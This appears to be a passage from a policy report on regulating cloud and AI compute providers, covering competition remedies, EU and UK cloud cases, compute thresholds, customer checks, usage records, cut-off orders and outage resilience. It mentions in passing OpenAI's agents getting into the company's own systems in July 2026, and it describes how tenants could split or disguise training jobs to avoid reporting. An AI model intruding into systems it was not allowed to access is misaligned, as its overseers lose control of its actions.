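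For portability, a provider would have to hand over the customer's data without undue delay, in a usable format and free of charge. For interoperability, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would publish an annual list of the most widely used product types that could feasibly, in technical terms, be made to work across clouds. Products of these types would have to do so, and providers would generally have to use open standards.

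These rules address the best-documented complaint and interfere less with the companies than a break-up would. Switching would still not be easy, because a customer that wrote its software around AWS's own tools would have to rewrite it, and large transfers would take time. If providers cannot charge for moving data out, they will probably recover the cost through their general prices, so customers that stay will subsidise those that move.

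### Where to divide the companies

Neutrality rules depend on an enforcer to catch favouritism. Structural separation is meant to remove the motive for it, since an independent cloud provider has no model or retail business of its own to favour. Congress has imposed separation before. It barred railways from owning coal mines in 1906 and has long kept banks out of most other commerce.

Under Ramzanali's proposal, a company that owns cloud infrastructure or platform services could not also own AI models, AI applications or finished software that customers use over the internet, such as Microsoft's Office 365. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its Gemini models, and Microsoft either its Azure cloud or Office. The companies would have 12 months to do so, and the separated businesses could not share directors or staff. A cloud provider could still use AI to improve its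 own operations.

*Engineering the Cloud Commons*, a proposal from the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly think tank, would instead separate the cloud business as a whole from the rest of the company. The dominant technology companies would have to sell their clouds, which would become independent companies under a dedicated regulator. One purpose is to stop an owner from using other products, such as an operating system, to tie customers to its cloud. For Europe, the institute's *Taming the Hyperscalers* also accepts functional separation, in which the cloud keeps its owner but operates at arm's length from it. Under Ramzanali's bill, even an independent AWS would have to give up Nova Act, Amazon's platform for AI agents.

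Neither line separates chips from clouds. Google could keep designing the chips in its data centres, and Nvidia could keep renting out its own. The bill also leaves out companies that use compute only in-house, so Meta could keep both its models and its data centres, a gap that Ramzanali acknowledges. Because the bill has no minimum size, SpaceX might have to choose between its models and its new rental business. The easier choice would be to stop renting out compute and use it only in-house, and the market would lose a supplier.

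Ramzanali thinks a break-up need not hurt shareholders, who would own the same businesses in separate companies, and notes that investors often value conglomerates at less than the sum of their parts. That may be right about share prices, but Ramzanali also says that the parent companies give their clouds ample funding and a dependable first customer. If so, an independent cloud might face higher borrowing costs and build less. Separation would also be very hard to reverse, which is a reason to try neutrality and portability first.

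### What controlling prices would involve

To stop a provider from charging everyone too much, a regulator would have to decide what it may earn. Regulators of electricity and water networks usually start from a formula:

revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + tax + (allowed return × asset base)

The asset base is the part of the investment in equipment that customers have not yet paid back. Depreciation is the part they pay back each year, and the allowed return compensates investors for the money they have not yet recovered. The regulator then sets prices that should bring in the total.

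If an operator has $10 billion of new assets, $1 billion a year in operating costs and an allowed return of 9 per cent, its first-year revenue requirement, ignoring tax, depends heavily on how long the regulator expects the assets to last.

| First year, in billions of dollars | Assets last 5 years | Assets last 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Depreciation | 2.00 | 0.67 |
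| Return at 9 per cent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Revenue requirement | 3.90 | 2.57 |

With the shorter life, customers pay about 52 per cent more in the first year for the same machines. Their annual payment then falls as they pay off the investment, to $3.72 billion in the second year and $3.18 billion in the fifth.

Misjudging the useful life of a power line by a few years makes little difference, because the line lasts several decades. The same error matters much more for AI chips, whose useful life depends on how soon something better arrives. If the regulator assumes 15 years but a new generation makes the chips uneconomic after five, customers will have paid back only a third of the $10 billion investment. The remaining $6.67 billion must come either from customers, who get nothing for it, or from investors, who will want a higher return next time. If the regulator assumes five years and the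 chips last ten, early customers pay the full price of the chips and later ones pay only the running costs.

The regulator could set a different life for each type of asset. If $4 billion of the total were buildings and power equipment that last 15 years, and $6 billion were chips that last five, the first-year figure would be $3.37 billion. But this would only narrow the argument to the chips, which are the most expensive part in this example and whose life is the hardest to predict.

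The formula also depends on customers staying and paying. A household cannot leave its electricity network, so the network can recover its costs over decades. But a compute customer might move to a newcomer with better chips, and the regulated operator would then not collect its allowed revenue. When chips are scarce, a price based on cost could be well below what people would pay, so the operator would need another way to decide who gets them, and tenants could profit by reselling their allocation.

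A regulator would also have to decide what to price. Amazon listed 356 cloud products in 2025 and Microsoft more than 300. Many share buildings, networks and staff, so the regulator would have to divide the common costs among them. If it set prices to give firms a return on their assets, firms would also have a reason to own too many. Price control therefore looks like the weakest of these remedies for compute, and even Ramzanali, who wants a good deal of regulation, left it out.

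### Where the European and British cases stand

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for very large digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to come under the law. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the two have led the market for nearly two decades, and proprietary features make it hard for businesses to switch. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply.

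The DMA normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, among other tests. Cloud providers sell mostly through contracts with organisations, which makes individual users hard to count, and neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud service met the thresholds. The Commission instead opened special investigations in November 2025 and reached a provisional view against both companies in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

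Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that two duties in the DMA clearly fit the cloud. A gatekeeper must let users switch between software services on its platform and provide continuous, real-time data portability. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Few of the other duties suit cloud computing, because the drafters had other platforms in mind. A third investigation, into whether the DMA can deal properly with cloud markets, is still open. Designation therefore gives Europe something like Ramzanali's portability rules, without price control or a break-up.

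The decision may not be final. Amazon says it will challenge it in court, and Microsoft objects to Google's omission (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Microsoft's complaint has some merit, since Google has recently been gaining share while Amazon and Microsoft lost it. Before the decision, the Open Markets Institute called for an investigation of Google and for DMA duties written specifically for the cloud, in *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*.

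Britain examined the same two leaders, Amazon and Microsoft, and chose a lighter approach. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended in July 2025, recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose specific rules on them. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to prioritise those cases. A law firm's analysis, Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, calls this a surprise. Amazon and Microsoft instead made commitments on egress fees and interoperability, which Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* describes as non-binding. The authority also announced that it would begin investigating Microsoft's business software in May 2026. Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status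 investigation into Microsoft* reports that the investigation concerns licensing terms that may restrict competition in the cloud.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission published on 3 June 2026, is instead meant mainly to get more data centres built and make Europe less dependent on foreign providers. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the proposal includes a target of tripling EU data centre capacity in five to seven years, faster permits in special zones and common rules for public bodies that buy cloud services. Several European organisations support the plan, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

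The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is not yet law. According to Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, the Parliament's two lead negotiators have proposed, among other changes, that national plans take account of electricity and water supplies, and governments are preparing amendments in the Council. Public purchasing could in principle help smaller providers grow, but Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argues that the present text is more likely to preserve the status quo.

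### Would more competition make failures less harmful?

None of these remedies would directly help someone who cannot reach a helpline because AWS is down, but some could help indirectly. A business that keeps a working copy of its systems on a second cloud can switch to it when the first one fails, and interoperability makes that copy cheaper to maintain. Simple portability is much less useful in a 15-hour outage because a transfer can take weeks. Even a working copy needs free machines to run on, and a rush of customers from a failed cloud could overwhelm its competitor, much as AWS's own servers overwhelmed part of its system during the recovery in October 2025.

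Having more providers can make a total loss of service less likely, even if failures become more frequent. Suppose one provider serves everybody and has a 1 per cent chance each year of a day-long failure. If ten equal providers replace it, each with the same 1 per cent chance and failing independently, the chance that at least one fails in a given year rises to about 9.6 per cent, but each failure affects only a tenth of the customers. The average loss of service stays the same, but a day on which everybody loses service becomes almost impossible. This reduces public risk because a society can generally cope better with ten small outages than with one that stops hospitals, banks and airlines together.

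The calculation holds only if the small providers are as reliable as the large one. If each small provider had a 2 per cent chance of failure, the average loss would double. Ramzanali accepts that the cloud may generally be more secure than the systems organisations build for themselves, and some of that advantage may come from size. The argument for smaller providers depends on failure rates by provider size, which Ramzanali does not supply.

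The assumption that providers fail independently is also a strong one. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which the Open Markets Institute cites as a warning about concentrated clouds, happened because a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. It is a poor example, because ten competing clouds whose customers all ran the same security software would have had the same problem. Spreading work across providers makes a service more reliable when one provider can replace another, but less reliable when the service needs all of them to be working at once. If a payment must pass through two clouds, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 2 per cent.

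Structural separation would do little about outages, because an independent AWS would have the same customers, software and data centres in Virginia. It might help more with harmful use, because a developer such as Google would have to rent computing power from an outside company that could cut it off. That company would still depend on the developer's reports, however.

Despite its difficulties, price control has the practical advantage that a regulator can order an operator to keep spare capacity and let it recover the cost from customers. In the earlier example, another $1 billion of equipment with a five-year life would add $290 million to the first year's bill, or about 7 per cent. In a freely competitive market, a provider that paid for spare capacity might lose customers to a cheaper rival that had none. But an operator with a fixed income can raise its profit by skimping on maintenance,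 so the regulator would also need to enforce reliability standards.

More competition could make harmful use harder to stop. A tenant that one provider refused would have more providers to try, some with few staff to check new customers. Free portability of data and models would also make switching easier. Unless the law made an exception, a provider that suspended a tenant for preparing an attack might have to hand over the tenant's data and models for use with another provider.

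## Which companies and facilities would be covered

A law that puts duties on compute operators has to define who counts as one, since both Amazon and a university with a few racks in a basement run AI chips. Ramzanali's bill sets no minimum size, on the grounds that the cloud market has hardly any small businesses and that newcomers should meet the same standards as everyone else. That is defensible for competition rules, but safety duties need a cut-off because public risk depends on scale. A legislature could base the cut-off on the size of a facility, the amount of computation that goes into one job, or the number of essential services that depend on the operator.

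Facility size is a loose guide to the risk of harmful use. A large cluster, a group of chips networked to work together, can train an advanced model or run thousands of copies of one, but its owner may use it only to select advertisements. The amount of computation in a single job is a better guide, though still an imperfect one, because it reflects what a tenant is doing. Neither measure is much help in assessing the risk from service failure, which depends on how many services rely on the operator. Before the AWS outage of October 2025, a count of every AI chip in Northern Virginia would not have shown a regulator how many helplines would stop working.

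Dependence is also the hardest of these quantities to measure, and no law has a standard figure for it. Ramzanali proposes that the US government designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure, a label for systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The government recognises 16 such sectors and currently includes the cloud under information technology. A separate designation would help the Department of Homeland Security track data centres and share threat intelligence. But it would apply to a whole sector and lead mostly to voluntary cooperation, so a legislature would still have to decide which companies owe which duties.

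A more useful test would count the hospitals, payment systems, emergency lines and similar services that would stop within hours if an operator failed and have no working substitute. The operator's customer list would not be enough to identify them. If a hospital rents its records software from a company that rents machines from AWS, AWS knows about the software company but might not know about the hospital. The regulator would have to ask the hospital, much as EU financial regulators ask banks which cloud providers they rely on before designating those providers. It should also designate the provider rather than a building, because in October 2025 one defect caused a failure in Virginia to affect AWS customers worldwide.

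### The thresholds in past and present law

Lawmakers have had much more practice with computation thresholds, which count operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total number of operations in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. Operations per second would then be its speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used both measures.

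| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, models | More than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or 10²³ if the training data are mainly biological sequences | Developer reports on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Owner reports the cluster's location and capacity | Revoked January 2025 |
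| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Developer assesses and reduces systemic risks and reports serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of at least $100 million | Developer submits a safety plan and takes reasonable care | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Result of a classified test of a model's cyber abilities | Developer may give the government early access | In force, voluntary |

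No general compute threshold now applies at federal level in the United States. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on returning to office (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Its replacement, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models" on the basis of a classified benchmark. It does not authorise mandatory licensing. A test of ability measures danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it requires a model to test, so it can't be used to identify in advance which data centre a regulator should watch.

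The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is lower than the revoked American one, and a model above it is legally presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The two laws may also count computation differently. The AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, whereas published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists further questions that a statute would have to settle, including whether repeated work counts twice when a developer restarts a failed run from an earlier point, and whether a model's total keeps rising if it goes on learning after release.

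Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold set at ten times the current record would cover ordinary leading models in less than two years. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes raising the threshold over time. It would then affect only the few companies capable of the largest training runs, each perhaps once or twice a year.

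More efficient training methods are a reason to lower the threshold instead of raising it, so the choice depends on the law's purpose. A regulator should raise the threshold if it wants to follow the leading developers, and lower it to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. If the duties fall on operators, raising it is more practical because the number of regulated sites stays manageable.

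### A cluster that passes one threshold and not the other

Speed and distance criteria can classify the same machines differently. Suppose a data centre has 100 megawatts of power, and each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts and can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second.

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 = about 71,000 chips

71,000 × 10¹⁵ = about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

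That is below the 2023 order's cluster threshold of 10²⁰, so the owner would not have had to report it. Suppose a developer trains one model there for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they achieve 30 per cent of their maximum speed.

7.1 × 10¹⁹ × 0.3 × 7.8 million = about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The model would pass the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after 54 days and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in less than six. On these assumptions, a cluster needs about 140 megawatts to reach the order's speed threshold but only about 60 to train a model above 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A cluster between those sizes could produce a reportable model without being reportable itself.

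This may not matter if the developer reports the model. But the order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs. The order's interim definition covered only runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign tenant could have rented the whole 100-megawatt site for 90 days without triggering a report. Requiring either condition instead of both would have closed that gap.

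The order did not specify the numerical precision of the operations either. AI chips can typically perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Counted in 8-bit operations, the example cluster would reach 1.4 × 10²⁰ per second, and its owner would have to report it. A threshold in megawatts would avoid this ambiguity and be easy to check against electricity bills, but it would let owners run more computing power without reporting it as chips did more work per watt.

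### Companies that use only their own data centres

Ramzanali leaves in-house compute out of the bill for two reasons. Companies of all sizes still keep some computers on their premises, so a wider rule would be hard to administer, and these companies do not distort the market for cloud services. The exclusion makes sense for a bill about market power.

Covering a facility only while it rents out capacity makes much less sense when the concern is harmful use. SpaceX's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, would come under Ramzanali's bill only while SpaceX rented capacity to outsiders. If the rentals stopped, the bill would no longer apply, even though the chips could still train the same models.

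In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) count companies that provide compute mainly to themselves as compute providers. They argue that an AI company should not escape oversight by classifying its use as internal. The 2023 order took the same approach by requiring reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large enough cluster.

A size threshold also deals with most of Ramzanali's worry about administration. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the order's threshold corresponds to 100,000 chips, far more than an ordinary company keeps on its premises. The threshold would still cover a large cluster used only to rank posts and advertisements, but registering its location and capacity would be a small burden, and the regulator could reserve closer scrutiny for very large training jobs. Duties about service failure should mostly stay with cloud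 providers. If a bank's own data centre fails, for example, the failure harms the bank's customers, whom a bank supervisor already protects.

### Split jobs, foreign sites and small clusters

A developer can also divide one job between providers. Suppose it rents 40,000 chips from each of two companies for 90 days, with the same speed and efficiency as before. Each cluster runs at 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and contributes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, so neither provider has anything to report under the 2023 thresholds, even though training the model took 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in total. Splitting a job slows training, because links between sites are slower than links within one, but developers would have a reason to do it if a rule covered only single data centres. The regulator could ask the developer for the total, or it could set a lower reporting threshold for providers and add up their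 reports by customer, which works only if the providers know who their customers really are.

Foreign sites are harder to cover. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The rules would not have covered a developer that rented from an independent foreign provider. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that American lawmakers have unusual reach because the largest cloud providers are based in the United States, but that strict rules may push developers abroad and encourage other governments to build their own clouds. The EU has less need to control the data centre because its duties apply to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer trained them.

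When the risk is service failure, the location of the customers matters more than the location of the machines. If American hospitals depended on a data centre in Ireland, a dependence test could cover its operator, though American inspectors would need Irish cooperation to enter the building.

No plausible threshold would cover small clusters that run downloadable models. At the same efficiency, a cluster of 100 chips would need about 106 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but its operator can download a model that another company has trained and run it the same day. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the existing compute thresholds do not address inference.

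Lowering the threshold to 100 chips would cover many universities, hospitals and small firms, including defenders like Hugging Face, which used a downloadable model to study the July attack. If the 100 chips belong to a large cloud provider, the provider's duties can cover its small customers. If they are in somebody's basement, regulation of compute operators will probably miss them, and protection has to depend on whether the developer publishes the model and how well potential victims defend themselves.

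### Regulating the developer instead

Many proposals would regulate the companies that build models but not data centres. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover any company spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, so lawmakers would have to revise a spending threshold less often than one based on models. A high enough threshold would also spare startups.

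Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Once a drug company has shipped a batch of pills, little it does can make them more dangerous, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Some of a developer's risks don't depend on the size of any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, a disloyal employee might sabotage a safety system, or two models that were harmless separately might be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan are arguing mainly against rules for models and for uses of AI, but their reasoning also counts against relying on operators, because a cloud provider knows little about its tenants' staff, secrets or experiments.

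California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposes that federal law go further. His principles for frontier legislation are risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on using AI to speed up AI development, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The proposals would bind every frontier company and have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

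Critics objected that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic was too broad or too weak. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A rough cost estimate supports his objection. With the chips in the earlier example and an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $19 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

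A spending test answers Sacks's objection. California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, would apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that the bill would cap the share of compute such a developer may use for that research.

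Developer-based rules leave gaps that regulating operators could fill. They would not address cloud outages, for example. Amazon might qualify as a developer because it trains models, but its duties would then cover those models, not the database that failed in Virginia. The rules would also miss a criminal who rents machines to run someone else's downloadable model, because that person develops nothing. In that case, the cloud provider may be the only company able to intervene.

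Another weakness is that developers largely report on themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no law requires their safety practices to be adequate. This mainly supports stricter duties on developers. But Heim and colleagues, who also doubt that self-reporting is reliable, want operators to check what developers report, as a complement to developer rules. It seems better to give developers the main duties on harmful use while operators keep independent records and have the power to cut off the machines.

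Such records could help enforce SB 27, but only partly. Heim and colleagues think billing and basic hardware data are probably enough to estimate how much computation a tenant has used and whether it was training or running a model. A provider could therefore check the total against which the bill's cap applies. It would have more trouble checking the research share, because running a model for customers and running one to help the developer's own researchers would look alike in these records. Without access to the tenant's code and data, the provider would have to take the developer's word for how much of the computation went to research. A developer with its own data centres would have no outside provider to check even the total.

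## Safety duties: security, customer checks, records and cut-off

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers in regulating AI: securing infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them and limiting access to enforce rules. To see how well a provider could perform each role, suppose a developer wants to rent 50,000 AI chips for 90 days to train a model. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental would cost $216 million.

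### Securing the site

The provider has to protect the machines before the customer starts using them. Cloud providers normally supply the guards, locks and cameras, keep the hardware's built-in software up to date and separate each customer's work from everyone else's. The customer looks after its own code, passwords and staff. The provider therefore knows its own security well, but would have to inspect the customer's systems to judge theirs.

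Heim and colleagues think this division of labour, when both parties do their share, stops most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not skilled hackers backed by a state. They suggest stronger security standards for sites that can train the most advanced models, and note that American law already requires data centres that hold health or defence data to take precautions. Such standards would have to bind the developer too, because better security at the data centre would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of the company's own systems in July 2026.

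### Identifying the customer

The most detailed plan for checking customers is Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Their scheme would cover only customers whose total computation exceeds a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

A provider already has the customer's name, billing address, bank details and the IP addresses its staff log in from. The scheme would add proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet it, and keep a record of its decision.

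Some customers would cross the threshold only after months of use, so Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of it. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The developer would trigger the warnings after about 39 and 62 days and reach the threshold after 77. The provider could predict this from the size of the order and finish the checks before the rental began.

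Customer checks can miss dangerous customers and flag innocent ones. A front company may have genuine incorporation papers and a nominal owner, and AI tools can help forge identity documents. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues point to banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Some of the warning signs that Egan and Heim suggest reporting to the government would catch innocent customers. One is a director with a current post at a research institution in a "country of concern", who could be an ordinary academic. Another is a request for much more compute than today's leading models need, which could come from anyone seriously trying to build a better model. Such signs justify asking further questions but are poor grounds for refusing a customer.

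A dishonest developer could also divide its order among several providers, as criminals split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. Heim and colleagues think a threshold slightly above today's models would make this difficult. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computation, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. But a developer could still split a training run of less than twice the threshold between two providers. Providers could detect such splitting by comparing customer lists, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names they have in common. Competition law may restrict such exchanges, so Egan and Heim want the antitrust authorities to publish guidance.

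Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for compute providers because customer checks would apply to so few customers. They also report that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Compute providers could likewise neglect customer checks if the penalties are too weak to take seriously.

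### What became of the American rules

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft a rule requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report large training runs, and the department published its proposal in January 2024. According to BIS, the department's export-control bureau, the rule would have required providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, and would have let the government restrict malicious users' access.

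The proposal covered foreign customers of every size, unlike Egan and Heim's scheme. The industry group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal's definition of a cloud service lacked a coherent scope and that the proposal gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" check involved. A high threshold would address much of the first objection by exempting ordinary customers.

The department appears never to have completed the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Curl and Rozenshtein described the customer-check requirements as "in flux" a year later. They also listed a September 2024 rule on reporting security measures and safety tests as only proposed. On 8 December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the government to require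 cloud providers to screen customers that develop AI and to report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Any rule Microsoft supports deserves careful scrutiny, partly because Microsoft can afford a compliance department more easily than a new competitor can.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, the bill would do little to make unwilling providers look for misuse.

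An export rule issued on 16 November 2026 goes further by requiring suppliers to get a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that serves companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, above a limit on computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", or about 760 H100 chips at roughly 15,800 units each. The rule takes effect once the Federal Register publishes it.

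To comply, a supplier must find out where its customers are headquartered, so the rule indirectly creates a customer check. But the check covers only nationality and would not identify a dangerous American customer. The rule's effect inside the United States is also unclear. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, still described data centres on American soil as a loophole in December, and reported that the Commerce Department had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips there under both Trump and Biden.

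### Recording the computation and classifying the job

Once training starts, the provider's bills record how many chips the developer has and for how long. Multiplying by the chips' top speed gives a ceiling:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds = 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations

The true figure depends on how efficiently the developer uses the chips. At 30 per cent of top speed the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the threshold, but at 20 per cent it is about 7.8 × 10²⁵, below it. The bill would be the same in both cases. For a better estimate, the provider needs readings from the machines, such as their power use, the traffic between servers and the counters on each chip that track its work. Many providers already collect some of this for maintenance, but they may not be able to read the counters if the tenant rents bare machines and controls all the software on them.

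Even an exact total doesn't show how large the final training run was, because developers also experiment before and during training. Egan and Heim note that a project may use two to four times as much computation as the training alone. If half of this developer's 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations were for experiments, the final run would fall below the threshold. The provider therefore also needs to know what kinds of jobs the tenant ran.

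Training and running a model usually look different from outside. In training, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A model that serves the public exchanges data with its users all day. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used this sort of data to identify AI jobs by type of model with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre, because the researchers who tested the classifiers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

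Even 95 per cent accuracy would not be good enough for automatic enforcement. Suppose a provider classifies 10,000 jobs a year, 100 of which are reportable training runs, and gets 95 per cent of each kind right. It would correctly flag 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues sensibly propose that the tenant first declare what it is doing. The provider would then compare the declaration with the machine data and investigate any mismatch.

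A tenant can disguise a job by changing the job's pattern of work, but the job then runs less efficiently. A 10 per cent loss of efficiency would add more than $20 million to the cost of this rental, which would deter a business more than it would deter a hostile government.

The provider cannot tell from these readings what data the developer used or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. At present the provider could learn that only by inspecting the developer's code and data. *Confidential computing* may eventually offer another way. It uses hardware that hides the developer's work from the provider but can prove a particular fact about it, such as that the developer ran a required test. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has yet fully validated these methods in commercial use.

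### Acting on an order

Suppose that on day 60 the regulator learns that the developer lied about its owners, and orders the provider to stop the work. The provider can close the account almost immediately. It can also reduce the number of chips or suspend a single job. But it cannot reliably block one model, since it doesn't see which model is running. The regulator would have to name an account or a job, and a mistake could stop unrelated work.

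The provider also needs to know that the order is lawful. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The powers then under discussion did not cover domestic customers. They recommend formal rules on access to very large amounts of compute, official channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority. They would keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider's suspicion should not automatically lead to a shutdown, and an order may be based on intelligence that the provider has never seen.

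Developers that own their data centres have no outside provider to stop them. For these developers, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, operating licences and direct inspection, though constitutional limits on inspection would apply.

### Keeping essential services running

Providers that hospitals, banks and emergency lines depend on should have reliability duties, because closing one developer's account does not address service failures. The AWS outage of October 2025 suggests what those duties should cover.

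A provider might have to offer these customers backup capacity in a second, independent region. A hidden link between regions, like the login defect in the AWS outage, could make the backup useless. A regulator could test for such links by having the provider disconnect a region under controlled conditions to see what stops working elsewhere. The backup also needs spare machines. If three equal regions share the work and one fails, each of the other two must take on 50 per cent more work, so none can normally be more than two-thirds full. With ten regions, each could be 90 per cent full. The duty would therefore cost large providers proportionately less than small ones.

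Recovery needs testing as well. A drill in which thousands of machines reconnected at once might have exposed the re-registration problem that prolonged the AWS outage. A regulator that read only the written recovery plan could easily miss such a weakness. Providers can also learn their real recovery times from these drills.

Limits on shared points of failure are harder to write. One rule would require providers to introduce new control software one region at a time, with a pause between regions. That would help against defects that appear quickly, but less against defects like the one that hit Microsoft in November 2026, which was in a fix the company had begun to deploy in the summer. Long pauses would also delay urgent security repairs. For a few vital functions, such as logging in, a simpler fallback that runs on different software would give better protection, because a single defect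 would be less likely to disable both the main system and the fallback.

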